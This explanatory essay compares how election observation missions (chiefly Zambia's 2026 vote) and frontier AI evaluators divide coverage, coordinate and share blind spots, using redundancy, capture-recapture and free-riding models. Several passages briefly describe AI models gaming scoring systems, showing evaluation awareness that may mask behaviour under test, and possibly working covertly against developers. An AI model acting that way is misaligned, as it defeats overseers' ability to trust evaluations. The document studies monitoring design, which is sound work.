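# How independent monitoring organisations divide coverage and agree methods, in election observation and frontier AI evaluation

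## What monitoring organisations divide between them

Election observation means systematically gathering information about how a country runs an election, analysing it impartially, and publishing a conclusion about the character of the vote. This definition follows the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, adopted at the United Nations in 2005. According to the ACE Project, an online reference work on running elections, the number of organisations supporting the declaration has grown from 22 to 55. Frontier AI evaluation means testing the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards.

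A monitor is an organisation that checks another party's conduct or product and reports what it finds. In both fields, several monitors usually observe the same election or test the same model, each with its own budget, mandate and method. How they divide the work determines what goes unexamined and affects how much weight a shared verdict deserves.

### One election and one model

On 13 August 2026 Zambians elected a president, a parliament and local councils at 13,529 polling stations. The European Union sent an observer mission, a team that an international organisation sends at the host state's invitation. Its members visited 419 stations in 113 of the 226 constituencies and monitored ten media outlets, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2026). Four African missions also came, and the Southern African Development Community (SADC, 2026) published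 the figures for all four together. SADC's observers reached 277 stations across all ten provinces. A joint mission of the African Union and COMESA, a trade bloc of eastern and southern African states, reached 740 stations in eight provinces. The International Conference on the Great Lakes Region had close to 100 observers, and a forum of southern African election commissions had 40.

The largest domestic effort came from the Christian Churches Monitoring Group (CCMG), a coalition of faith-based organisations. Its preliminary statement (CCMG 2026) reported 1,500 monitors who each stayed at one polling station in a random sample, 156 who moved around, and 330 long-term observers who had followed the campaign. Two smaller Zambian groups each covered one subject. ZAFOD, a federation of disability organisations, looked at whether voters with disabilities could use the polling stations, and TIZ,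 the national chapter of Transparency International, looked at breaches of the code of conduct.

Nobody seems to have assigned these roles. The Electoral Commission of Zambia decided who could observe, and CCMG drew its own sample. The four African missions' joint release lists each deployment but doesn't describe any agreed division of provinces or polling stations.

The AI case is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 together with Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic examined the model and published a system card, a developer's report on a model's capabilities, risks and tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested an early version, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. After the release, Gray Swan, a startup, ran Fable 5.2 through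 scenarios that measure how often a model games a scoring system instead of doing the task. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

METR worked on the version the developer provided, and Gray Swan worked on what the public could use. Neither arrangement resembles a plan to cover the whole model.

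### Who the monitors are

Citizen observers (nonpartisan domestic organisations such as CCMG) and international missions are both third parties, which means they are neither the monitored party nor under its control, though they may still depend on it for access or money. Party agents work for a contestant. They were present at 99 per cent of the stations that the EU mission observed, and no neutral organisation came near that coverage. allAfrica's *Zambia Opposition Leader Claims Election Victory Amid Reports of Violence* reports that on 14 August the opposition candidate Brian Mundubile claimed victory on the strength of his party's own parallel count. CCMG's estimate, published later, gave him 42.3 per cent. The election authority runs the vote and decides which monitors to admit, and it is also the main body being monitored.

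An AI developer combines these last roles and also does a large part of the testing. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much of that work stays inside the companies. Other organisations include specialist evaluators such as METR, government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and auditors, who check whether a company followed its procedures rather than measure what its model can do.

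### Five terms

**Coverage** is the share of places, stages, subjects or risks that at least one monitor examines. In Zambia, the EU, AU–COMESA and SADC missions and CCMG's stationary monitors could together have reached at most 2,936 polling stations, about 22 per cent of the total, and only if no two of them went to the same station. Gray Swan tracks 17 indicators for AI models, but nobody can calculate what share of the risks any set of indicators covers, because there is no complete list of the ways a model can go wrong.

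**Overlap** is the coverage that two or more monitors share. EU observers met at least one citizen observer in 42 per cent of their observations. CCMG had stationary monitors at only 11 per cent of stations, so chance meetings with them cannot account for the figure. It probably also includes meetings with mobile monitors and other citizen groups, and a shared preference for easily reached stations may have raised it further. In AI evaluation, Anthropic and METR both examined how much Anthropic's models speed up AI research.

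**Independence** is the freedom to choose what to examine, how to examine it and what to publish, without control by the monitored party, a funder or another monitor. The 2005 Declaration rules out money from the host government. It is harder to place the mission of the Electoral Commissions Forum, whose 40 observers came from 11 election commissions. ECF-SADC's *Release of Preliminary Statement* (2026) calls the Forum an independent association, and no Zambian official controlled it as far as anyone has reported, but its mission also undertook to give "peer support" to the commission that it was observing. Gray Swan's position is mixed in a similar way. It funds its own rankings, and it has also developed 12 safety tests jointly with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. (Nvidia's models came out among the worst, which at least does not look like a favour.)

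Two results are **comparable** if any difference between them comes from what was measured and not from how it was measured. The EU mission found that staff did not consistently check voters for traces of indelible ink at 26 per cent of the stations it observed, while CCMG reported such checks at "essentially 100%" of stations. The EU mission also saw voters turned away at 18 per cent of stations because they were not on the register there. CCMG's figure was less than 1 per cent, but it counted only stations that turned away five or more eligible voters, so the gap is at least partly due to different definitions. The ink figures may differ for the same reason, or because EU observers visited a scattering of stations while CCMG's stayed all day in a random sample, but the published statements do not show which.

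In a starker example from AI, METR estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, while Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for autonomy. Mowshowitz reads the two findings as contradictory, but notes that METR's figure refers to a different, internal model, and that the early version METR tested was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

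A **shared blind spot** is a fault that every monitor misses because they share a method, data source, partner or assumption. Observers from several organisations described voting in Zambia as calm and broadly orderly, and CCMG's own monitors agreed with the count at every station they watched. After the official result came out, CCMG (2026) compared it with its parallel vote tabulation, an independent estimate made from the counts at a random sample of stations. The estimate gave President Hakainde Hichilema 56.0 per cent, plus or minus 1.7. Europa Press' *La UE reconoce la reelección de Hichilema en Zambia* (2026) reported an official figure above 60 per cent. CCMG concluded that the totals of 30 constituencies contained votes added after the station counts, though not enough to change the winner.

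It could also compare the counts at 24 stations with the tally centres' records. At ten of them, the ruling party's vote was higher in the tally centre's records, by 178 on average. All 24 stations were in the only four constituencies whose records observers had obtained, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem was. They do show that the extra votes appeared after the stations had counted. Monitors who watch only voting and counting will miss such votes, however many monitors there are.

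AI models can show evaluation awareness, the tendency to recognise that they are being tested. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the previous Astra. In Gray Swan's comparison, the same model had the lowest rate of gaming, 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. The low rate may reflect good behaviour, or the model may have noticed the test. A second evaluator using different staged scenarios would face the same doubt.

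### Four ways to divide the work

Election observation divides naturally by place. AU–COMESA observed in eight provinces and the Electoral Commissions Forum in five. If two missions skip the same remote district, the gap can go unnoticed when the total number of observers is large. The nearest equivalent in AI evaluation is the choice of model, version or product. Gray Swan compares released models from many developers, while METR examined one early version of a model from one of those developers.

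*By stage.* SADC's *Preliminary Statement* (2026) covers the pre-election period, voting and counting, and leaves the management of results to a later report. ODIHR, the election office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, sometimes sends long-term observers but no election-day teams, for instance when it expects few serious problems at polling stations (ACE Project, *The Structure of International Election Observation Missions*). The Declaration allows this if the mission draws no conclusions about parts of the process it did not observe. For AI models, the stages are training, the weeks before release, and public use.

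Some monitoring organisations divide coverage by subject, as ZAFOD and TIZ did in Zambia, whether or not they ever discussed it. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators that divide work on its models in the same way, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research looks at whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce searches for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models while they train.

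*By method.* The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the institute's change of name in February 2025, describes four techniques:

- automated question sets;
- tasks that a model must carry out as an agent, with tools;
- red teaming, in which experts probe the model by hand;
- studies of whether people do a task better with the model than without it.

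The institute used all four because each has its own weakness. Automated tests are quick and broad but do not reflect real use, and red teaming probes in depth but usually tests each scenario only once.

The first three divisions extend coverage. Division by method can also let one monitor find problems that another's technique cannot detect. CCMG found the added votes by comparing a sample with a total. Visiting more stations would have extended coverage without revealing them.

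### Four degrees of coordination

At the lowest level, organisations do not coordinate at all. Gray Swan can choose its scenarios and publish its results without telling anyone, and any overlap with METR's tests is accidental.

At the next level of coordination, organisations share their plans but keep their methods and findings separate. The AU-COMESA EOM's *Arrival Statement* (2026), dated three days before the vote, announced that the mission would meet other observers and publish its findings on 15 August. The other three African missions presented theirs in Lusaka on the same day. When the commission suspended counting on 14 August, the heads of the international missions jointly urged the ruling party and the main opposition to calm down, but each mission kept its own verdict. The UK institute worked at about this level when it chose its areas of testing partly to avoid duplicating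 work elsewhere, which requires some knowledge of what others are doing.

Some organisations go further and form a coalition with one method. Four Zambian church bodies founded CCMG in 2014, according to Agence Fides' *Le dépouillement parallèle mené par des organismes ecclésiastiques*, and in 2026 it had one sample and one set of results. Using a common method removes the problem of comparability inside the coalition, but any error in that method affects every member. The UK institute and its American counterpart took an early step in this direction when they agreed to begin joint testing.

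At the fourth degree, an authority assigns monitors or accredits them, which means formally recognising that an organisation may monitor or is competent to do so. Zambia's commission only accredited observers, but this still affected coverage. It opened accreditation on 21 July, three weeks after the EU mission had arrived, and the mission found that the slow procedure limited both the number of observers and where they could go. The EU's final report repeated the complaint, according to The Brussels Times' *EU report flags Zambia's campaign inequalities, calls for urgent electoral reforms*. OpenAI's agreements are closer to assignment because they settle which evaluator examines what. Like Zambia's commission, OpenAI decides who may monitor it.

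### How the two fields differ

| | An election | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| When | On a fixed date; a missed moment does not come back | Repeatedly, for as long as someone can run it |
| Where | Thousands of stations at once | Identical copies of one system |
| What limits monitors most | People, travel, accreditation | Access, and time before release |
| Who lets them in | The host state and its election authority | The developer; after release, any user can test the public version |
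| What a second monitor can repeat | A check of the records | The test itself, on the same version |

AI evaluation ought to have the advantage in the last row. Nobody can rerun Zambia's 13 August vote, so any dispute about it has to be settled from records, and EU EOM (2026) reported six days after the vote that the electoral commission had confirmed it would not publish results by polling station. Two evaluators who disagree about a model can run each other's tests, but only if both have the same version and put similar effort into elicitation, the prompting, tools and settings that bring out a model's full capability. The UK institute estimated that a light automated round would take one to two weeks, including reporting, and its most thorough round several weeks, so a short window before release pushes evaluators towards the quicker methods.

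AI evaluators have less secure access than election observers. ODIHR has a standing invitation to observe elections in every member state of its parent organisation. The UK institute has had to rely on developers' willingness to give it access, and in September Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged that outside evaluators would have the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the November agreements fall short of that pledge.

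### What kinds of evidence exist

The evidence on whether coordination helps is uneven. Formal models show what follows if monitors make related errors or leave demanding work to each other, but not whether real monitors behave that way. Records from coalitions and missions show what organisations agreed and did, mostly by those organisations' own accounts. Field experiments that send observers to randomly chosen polling stations can isolate the effect of a monitor's presence, though usually in only one country each. Cross-national statistical studies cover many elections but are less able to distinguish causation from correlation.

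The record for AI is shorter. System cards, which developers write, show who tested what. Joint tests are more informative about comparability, because several institutes run the same exercise and can see where their results differ. Incident reports show what the monitors missed, but only in cases that became known. Accreditation rules set out who may admit or exclude a monitor, though practice may differ. Fields such as financial auditing have decades of experience with who should choose the inspector.

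## Models of overlap, shared blind spots and free riding

If two organisations send observers to the same polling station, or test the same AI model for the same weakness, one of them could have looked elsewhere. Whether that overlap is wasteful depends on how often a competent monitor misses a fault, and on whether a second monitor would miss the same one. Simple probability models make both questions precise, and basic game theory addresses whether the second monitor will make the effort to look.

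The political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap between government agencies in his 1969 paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, against the administrative ideal of giving each task to exactly one unit. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes his argument at length. Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's result that a system with enough spare parts can be more reliable than any single part, and that reliability rises much faster than the number of spares. He acknowledged that the cost may still be prohibitive where no failure is acceptable.

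Landau also argued that nobody could detect error in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). The blog gives the example of rocket prices. The US Defense Department was paying over $400 million per launch on average, and only a rival rocket from SpaceX showed that a launch could cost less than $100 million. Similarly, when a monitor works alone, nobody can tell what it overlooked.

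### The gain from a second look

Suppose that each of n monitors finds a given fault with probability p, and that one monitor's success has no bearing on another's. Each misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The political scientist Jonathan Bendor illustrated the rule with car brakes, in a passage quoted by the blog Farnam Street. If a brake circuit fails one time in 10, two independent circuits fail together one time in 100, and three fail together one time in 1,000.

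Monitors are usually less reliable than brakes. With p = 0.6, one monitor finds 60 per cent of faults. A second adds 24 percentage points, bringing the total to 84 per cent, and a third adds fewer than ten, bringing it to about 94 per cent.

These gains depend on both monitors being able to look everywhere. If each has the staff to examine only half of the polling stations, and they take different halves, they find 60 per cent of all faults. If they take the same half, they find 84 per cent of the faults there and none elsewhere, or 42 per cent overall. A first look at any place finds a share p of its faults, here 0.6, and a second look adds p(1 − p), or 0.24. A second look is therefore worth more than a first look elsewhere only if a fault would do more than two and a half times as much harm as one elsewhere. On this reasoning, monitors with small budgets should mostly divide the work and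 overlap only on the places or risks that matter most. Landau's point about detecting error is a separate reason to keep some overlap, because nobody can estimate p without overlap.

### When every monitor has the same blind spot

The formula depends on independence, and monitors who share a method are not independent. Let b be the probability that a fault is of a kind that no monitor can see. If the fault is visible, each monitor finds it with probability q, independently of the others. A single monitor then succeeds with probability p = (1 − b)q, and n monitors together succeed with probability

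(1 − b)(1 − (1 − q)^n).

With b = 0.2 and q = 0.75, each monitor still finds 60 per cent of faults. The results differ from the earlier case only when there are several monitors.

| Monitors | Faults found if the monitors are independent | Faults found with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 79.9% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

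The same limit applies to redundant hardware. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, states that no amount of redundancy can reduce the risk of total failure below the risk of a single event that disables every unit. If such events matter, adding identical units beyond two or three usually helps little. Jones says that shared causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, but there is no reason to expect the same figure for election observers or AI evaluators. Some causes of shared failure among these groups have no counterpart in machinery, such as a common reliance on the host's permission to enter, or an error in a test set that several AI evaluators use.

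For diversity, Jones recommends components that use different technologies, come from different manufacturers and do not share power or location. The two monitors above together find 75 per cent of faults. Adding a third that uses a different method and finds only one fault in five, whether or not the others could have found it, raises joint detection to 80 per cent. An unlimited number of monitors using the original method could find no more than that. The Zambian church coalition used a second method of this kind when it compared station counts with official totals.

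A shared blind spot also reduces how much a reader can learn from clean reports. Suppose a reader initially puts the probability that a model has a serious fault at 50 per cent, and monitors never raise false alarms. If the monitors are independent, that probability falls to about 14 per cent after two clean reports and about 1 per cent after five. With the shared blind spot, it falls to 20 per cent after two clean reports, and three more lower it only to almost 17 per cent.

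### Estimating what everyone missed

Overlap has another use, which is to estimate how many faults nobody found. The method is called capture–recapture, and biologists use it to count animals. One monitor lists n1 faults, another lists n2, and m faults appear on both lists. If the lists are independent, the second monitor should have found the same share of the first monitor's faults as of all faults, so m/n1 is roughly equal to n2/N, where N is the unknown total. Rearranging gives

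N ≈ n1 × n2 / m.

If two monitors list 40 and 30 faults, with 12 in common, the estimated total is about 100. Together they found 58 different faults, so about 42 remain undiscovered. In the next table, the lists stay the same length and only the overlap changes.

| Faults on both lists | Different faults found | Estimated total | Apparently still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66 | 300 | 234 |
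| 12 | 58 | 100 | 42 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |

Shared methods tend to produce the bottom row. Two monitors with the same checklist find the same faults, so the overlap grows and the estimate falls to 60. They have found fewer faults than before, yet they appear to have missed hardly any. A division of labour produces the top row. Monitors who agree to look in different places will have few findings in common, and the formula then overestimates how many faults they missed. If they divide the work completely, m is zero and the formula gives no estimate. Monitors who coordinate to avoid duplication therefore lose one of the few ways of measuring how much they miss.

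The estimate can be wrong even if the monitors have never been in contact. Suppose there are 100 faults, half conspicuous and half obscure, and each monitor finds 80 per cent of the conspicuous ones and 20 per cent of the obscure ones. Each lists 50 faults, and about 34 appear on both lists, which gives an estimate of about 74 instead of 100. In the extreme case, a share b of the N faults is invisible to both monitors, and each independently finds a share q of the rest. Then n1 and n2 both equal (1 − b)qN, m equals (1 − b)q²N, and the formula returns exactly (1 − b)N, which is the number of visible faults only.

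### Counting the dead in Peru

Human rights researchers use capture–recapture to estimate deaths in armed conflicts where several organisations have each compiled an incomplete list of victims. The best-documented argument about the method's assumptions concerns Peru, where the state fought Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, between 1980 and 2000. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had six lists: its own, the ombudsman's, the Red Cross's and three from human rights organisations. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) describes how an 18-person team matched the records and found 21,951 different victims. The commission's statisticians used the overlaps between lists to estimate 69,280 deaths in all, and attributed 46 per cent to Shining Path and 30 per cent to the state.

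The second finding surprised people because five of the six lists recorded more killings by the state than by the guerrillas. One human rights organisation, COMISEDH, attributed 92.5 per cent of the deaths on its list to the state and 2.5 per cent to Shining Path. Of the 9,336 Shining Path killings known at the time, 9,034 were on the commission's own list. In 50 of the 59 regions, the lists overlapped too little to estimate the guerrillas' killings directly. The statisticians therefore estimated the killings by both sides together and subtracted their estimate for the state alone. They also merged the four smallest lists into one, which lost any information from the overlaps among those four.

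Silvio Rendón objected to this procedure for years. In *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts’ Casualties* (2012), he argued that a projection was not feasible when only one source had documented so many of the killings. In *Capturing Correctly* (2019), he estimated deaths directly for each perpetrator and concluded that the results did not support the commission. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a teaching site, he estimated about 48,000 deaths in total and attributed a much larger share of them to the state than the commission had.

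Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2019) replied with a further list, which a Peruvian ministry had compiled in a separate survey. It raised the number of known Shining Path victims to 17,687, more than the 15,089 Rendón had estimated for all victims, known and unknown. They also explained why his figure would be too low. Rendón had used only the nine regions where the lists overlapped enough for a direct estimate, then extrapolated to the rest. But a large overlap produces a low estimate, so selecting regions by overlap favours low estimates. Rendón's rejoinder put his direct estimate at 18,341 and pointed out that the new count was much closer to it than to the commission's 31,331. He added that the commission's method predicted negative numbers of killings in places, and called for a retraction.

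A count of known victims is only a minimum, so its closeness to one of the estimates is weak evidence for that estimate. The overlap between the lists is more informative. The ministry listed 12,442 Shining Path killings, of which 4,091 were already among the 9,336 on the older lists. The two-list formula gives a total of about 28,400 from these numbers, which is nearer to the commission's estimate than to Rendón's. This check is rough because it ignores differences between regions, and any matches missed between the lists would raise the result.

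Manrique-Vallier and colleagues later used seven lists and a model that allows some deaths to be easier to document than others. They estimated a conservative total of 58,234 and a more liberal one of 65,958, and again found that Shining Path had killed more people than the armed forces. Patrick Ball, a co-author, was also the first author of the 2003 study, so the new study was not an outside check on it. Still, the most persuasive evidence in the dispute was a new list from a different kind of collector, which added 8,351 Shining Path victims that none of the earlier six had recorded. More lists from organisations like COMISEDH would probably have increased agreement between lists but added few of those names.

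The method is harder to apply to elections or AI models than to deaths. A victim usually has a name, a place and a date of death, which help match records. Two evaluators may describe the same weakness in different words or at different levels of generality, so someone has to decide whether they found one fault or two. That decision determines m, which strongly affects the estimate.

### Who pays for the second check

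The models so far assume that every monitor does its share. But findings are usually public, so a monitor that does no checks still benefits from the work of one that does. Suppose detecting a fault is worth 10 to each of two monitors, whichever one detects it. Each check has a 50% chance of detecting the fault and reduces the payoff of the monitor that makes it by 3.

If nobody else is checking, a monitor gains 0.5 × 10 = 5 from a check that costs 3, so it goes ahead. A second check raises the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.75. The extra 0.25 is worth 2.5 to each monitor, which is less than the cost of 3, so neither has a reason to make the second check. But that check is worth 5 to the two monitors together, so it would leave the pair better off by 2.

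The monitors also have to settle who makes the first check. If only one checks, it ends up with 5 − 3 = 2, while the other gets the full 5. If they cannot agree and each decides at random, the stable outcome is for each to check 80 per cent of the time. The chance of detection is then 64 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if both always checked, and 4 per cent of the time neither checks. Agreeing to take turns would ensure that one monitor always checks, but detection would fall to 50 per cent because there would never be a second check. To reach 75 per cent, the monitors need an agreement that both will check, or a funder that pays for the second check.

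Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* finds the same problem in a model of legislators who supervise an agency. Auditing is costly, and the other legislators can learn what one of them finds. At some cost levels, the legislators together audit less than would serve their joint interest.

A missing second check is not always a sign of free riding. If the two monitors share a blind spot, the second check finds less. If the success rate of a single check stays at one half and b rises past about 0.29, a second check by the same method is worth less than 3 even to the two monitors together, so skipping it is sensible. An outsider who sees that only one organisation examined a risk cannot tell from that alone whether the others were shirking or had rightly judged that they would learn nothing new.

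Credit for finding faults can change the result. If a monitor gains an extra 2 in reputation whenever it finds a fault itself, the second check is worth 3.5 to it, so it will go. This may partly explain why independent organisations watch the same well-publicised elections and models, although the same motive gives them little reason to visit places nobody will read about.

### When more monitors make matters worse

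Landau treated agencies roughly as von Neumann treated components, which have no preferences. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that do have preferences. A political principal, such as a legislature, chooses how many agencies should handle a task, and each agency then chooses its own policy or how hard to work. Redundancy can help the principal when the agencies' aims differ from its own, but it helps less if even one agency has similar aims. Agencies may also leave the work to one another, so much so that several achieve less than one would alone. The principal may not need a duplicate if it can take the task away from an agency that disappoints it.

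Ting's agencies carry out policy and do not inspect anyone, so the model applies to monitors only by analogy. A foundation that pays for election observation, or a government that relies on AI evaluators, is like the principal. It would gain most from a second monitor when it doubts the aims of the first and cannot easily replace it.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons that Norman (2004) explains in *With safety and security, more can be less*. First, an added component can introduce a fault that disables everything, as when one of the new guards is working for the attackers. Second, people check less carefully when they know that others are checking. Third, people who feel safer take more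 risks.

All three have plausible equivalents in monitoring. Each evaluator with privileged access to an unreleased model adds another way for the model to leak. If the risk of a leak is 2 per cent per evaluator, it is almost 10 per cent for five. A developer that expects several outside tests may also do less testing of its own.

The middle reason, which Sagan calls social shirking, bears most directly on overlap. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the result depends heavily on how effectiveness is assumed to fall as guards are added. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard leaves every guard with 85 per cent of their previous effectiveness, or 95 per cent in a milder version. These rules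 give the following chances that at least one guard does the job.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per addition | Each keeps 85% per addition | Each keeps 95% per addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under the first rule, two guards are best and six are useless, while under the last, adding more does no harm. Bunn considered multiplication more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not consider six guards useless. He also noted that guards who feel outnumbered may run away, so a larger force could make each member more effective. No public data showed which curve was right.

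Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* partly supported Sagan. Infiltrators among the guards made security fall as the force grew. Shirking by itself wasted effort without lowering security, but it worsened the damage when there were also infiltrators. The finding that shirking alone does not backfire follows from Ghaffarzadegan's assumption that a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55 per cent, however many colleagues there are. With that floor, a larger force must eventually be stronger.

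### Putting numbers to the assumptions

None of these models is evidence that real monitors miss 40 per cent of faults, that a fifth of faults are invisible to everyone, or that a check costs 3. A record of failure often fits several models. Norman mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. He suspects that having so many reviewers made each one less careful. The reviewers could equally have shared a blind spot, and the crash is consistent with both explanations. If Norman is right, fewer reviewers would help, whereas a shared blind spot would call for a different kind of review.

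The models also leave out false alarms. If each of five independent monitors wrongly reports a fault 5 per cent of the time, at least one will do so about 23 per cent of the time, so a rule that any single alarm counts greatly increases false findings. Most of the formulas also assume that monitors want to find faults and will publish them. A monitored party that engages in forum shopping, inviting monitors it expects to be lenient, can increase the number of monitors without improving detection.

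To address the lack of data, Bunn proposed using exercises to measure how a guard's performance changes with the size of the force. American nuclear sites already staged mock attacks with laser-tag equipment. He warned that guards who know they are in a test are less likely to shirk. An equivalent for AI would be to plant known faults in a model and give it to several evaluators, only some of whom share a method. The results would give direct estimates of p and show how often evaluators miss the same fault. They would be less informative about faults that nobody has thought of planting. Researchers cannot stage fraud in a real election to see who notices, but they can vary where observers go.

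## How citizen observer coalitions cover an election

Citizen groups often form a coalition to decide who watches which polling station. A common body picks the stations, trains every observer on the same checklist and publishes one set of findings. The model dates back to the 1986 presidential election in the Philippines, which volunteers from NAMFREL, the National Citizens' Movement for Free Elections, observed. NAMFREL added up the results from the stations where it had people, and its total differed significantly from the official one, according to Nagore and Tuccinardi's history of citizen observation. The authorities still proclaimed Ferdinand Marcos the winner, but the findings helped build popular support for the coup that removed him about two weeks later.

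Groups in Chile and then Bulgaria stopped tallying results from whatever polling stations they could reach and used a statistical sample of stations instead. Brothers, Brown and colleagues count more than 170 such parallel vote tabulations over 35 years in *Process and Results Verification for Transparency* (2023). Their guide comes from the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American nonprofit that has advised many of the groups. In Africa, observers from nine countries have run more than 25 national tabulations, according to Realnews' *Citizens efforts have deterred election manipulation in Africa, says group* (2021). These observers include Ghana's Coalition of Domestic Election Observers (CODEO).

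These organisations have a common code, the Declaration of Global Principles for Nonpartisan Election Observation and Monitoring by Citizen Organizations. The Global Network of Domestic Election Monitors (GNDEM) requires every member to endorse it. Representatives of regional networks worked on the draft in Johannesburg in May 2010 and sent it to more than 125 groups for comment, with help from NDI and the United Nations. The Declaration accepts observation by one organisation, by a coalition, or by several groups working more or less separately. It calls on them to cooperate as closely as national circumstances allow, to avoid confusion over findings and "unnecessary duplication". That passage presents duplication only as a drawback and does not mention that it can expose errors.

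### Who decides and who watches

Four Christian organisations founded Zambia's CCMG, according to Agence Fides: the Council of Churches, the Evangelical Fellowship, the Catholic bishops' conference and a Jesuit research centre. A steering committee speaks for them. Its chairperson delivered the verdict on the 2021 result, News Diggers (2021) reported, and clergy from three of the four founders signed the 2026 verdict.

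According to Lusaka Times (2016), CCMG chose its monitors for the 2016 election from its member church organisations and trained them itself, and each monitor read aloud and signed a nonpartisan commitment. Mobile supervisors covered all 103 districts. By 2021, according to NDI, there were 181 supervisors for 1,500 stationary observers, or about one for every eight.

A coalition needs central staff who can receive and check thousands of reports in one night. Georgia's International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy (ISFED) is a single organisation, but it works in the same way. Its *Results of Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2020) reports that ISFED had about 1,000 observers at polling stations, 73 at district commissions and 78 mobile groups for the October 2020 parliamentary election. Twenty operators and 11 lawyers worked at its head office, and observers filed 200 formal complaints.

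CCMG divides its work mainly by stage of the election. Before the 2026 vote, it sent monitors to a statistical sample of more than 1,000 voter registration centres and analysed the new constituency boundaries. Its long-term observers, at least one in every constituency, documented 79 violent incidents during the campaign.

Disability access, by contrast, went into the common election-day checklist. CCMG's monitors found that voters had to climb steps at 77 per cent of stations, up from 48 per cent in 2021, and that 69 per cent of stations had Braille sleeves for ballot papers, up from 44 per cent. Because the monitors were at a random sample of stations, CCMG could apply these figures to the whole country. A specialist group can examine each station more closely, but it would need its own random sample to produce national figures.

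The coalition did not cover some subjects, including campaign finance, which Transparency International Zambia's *TI-Z Statement on the 2026 General Elections* (2026) lists among the topics the organisation monitored. TI-Z also followed polling, counting and tabulation across the country, which overlapped with CCMG's work.

### Parallel vote tabulation, step by step

The coalition sorts the election authority's list of polling stations into groups, called strata, by province, district and constituency, then draws a random sample from each group. In 2026 Lusaka province had 1,766 of Zambia's 13,529 stations, or 13.1 per cent, so CCMG drew 196 of the 1,500 stations in its sample from there. Sorting first prevents an unlucky draw from over-representing one region.

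Each monitor goes to the assigned station, however remote, because swapping it for an easier one would make the sample less random. CCMG's monitors arrived at 5:30 a.m. and stayed until officials had posted the result. In 2026, presiding officers kept out 11 accredited monitors by demanding extra documents, and let them in only after CCMG intervened.

Monitors watch officials count the ballots and send in the announced result, along with answers to questions about procedure. They do not count ballots themselves or ask anyone how they voted. CCMG received over 20,000 reports in 2026.

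Staff check the incoming figures for gaps and contradictions. After the election, ISFED also audits the observers' data, any changes that district commissions made to station records, the margin-of-error calculation and the database on election-day procedures, according to ISFED (2020).

Analysts use the results from the sampled polling stations to estimate each candidate's share of the vote, with a range around each estimate. If the official share falls inside the range, the sample supports the official count. CCMG (2021) says that an official result outside the range "has been manipulated", which assumes that the coalition itself has made no mistake.

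In 2021 CCMG finished its estimates by noon on the day after the vote but did not release them until the official result was out. It said it would have published them earlier if it had seen any sign of manipulation. Under the Declaration, each group decides when to publish, but should consider whether the reports are credible and sufficient, and any electoral rules on timing. It should also publish the sample and the margins of error with the findings.

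Delaying publication can leave a disputed claim of victory unanswered. On 14 August 2026, the opposition candidate, Brian Mundubile, claimed victory based on his party's own tally. CCMG's figures contradicted his claim and were ready before the official result came out, but the coalition did not publish them until 20 August.

### Where the margin comes from

Suppose all stations are the same size and a candidate's share varies between them with a standard deviation of s percentage points. For n stations drawn at random, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

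1.96 × s / √n.

If s is 20, the margin with 1,500 stations is 1.96 × 20 / 38.7, or about ±1.0 point. With 750 stations, it is about ±1.4 points. Doubling the number of observers therefore narrows the margin by less than a third.

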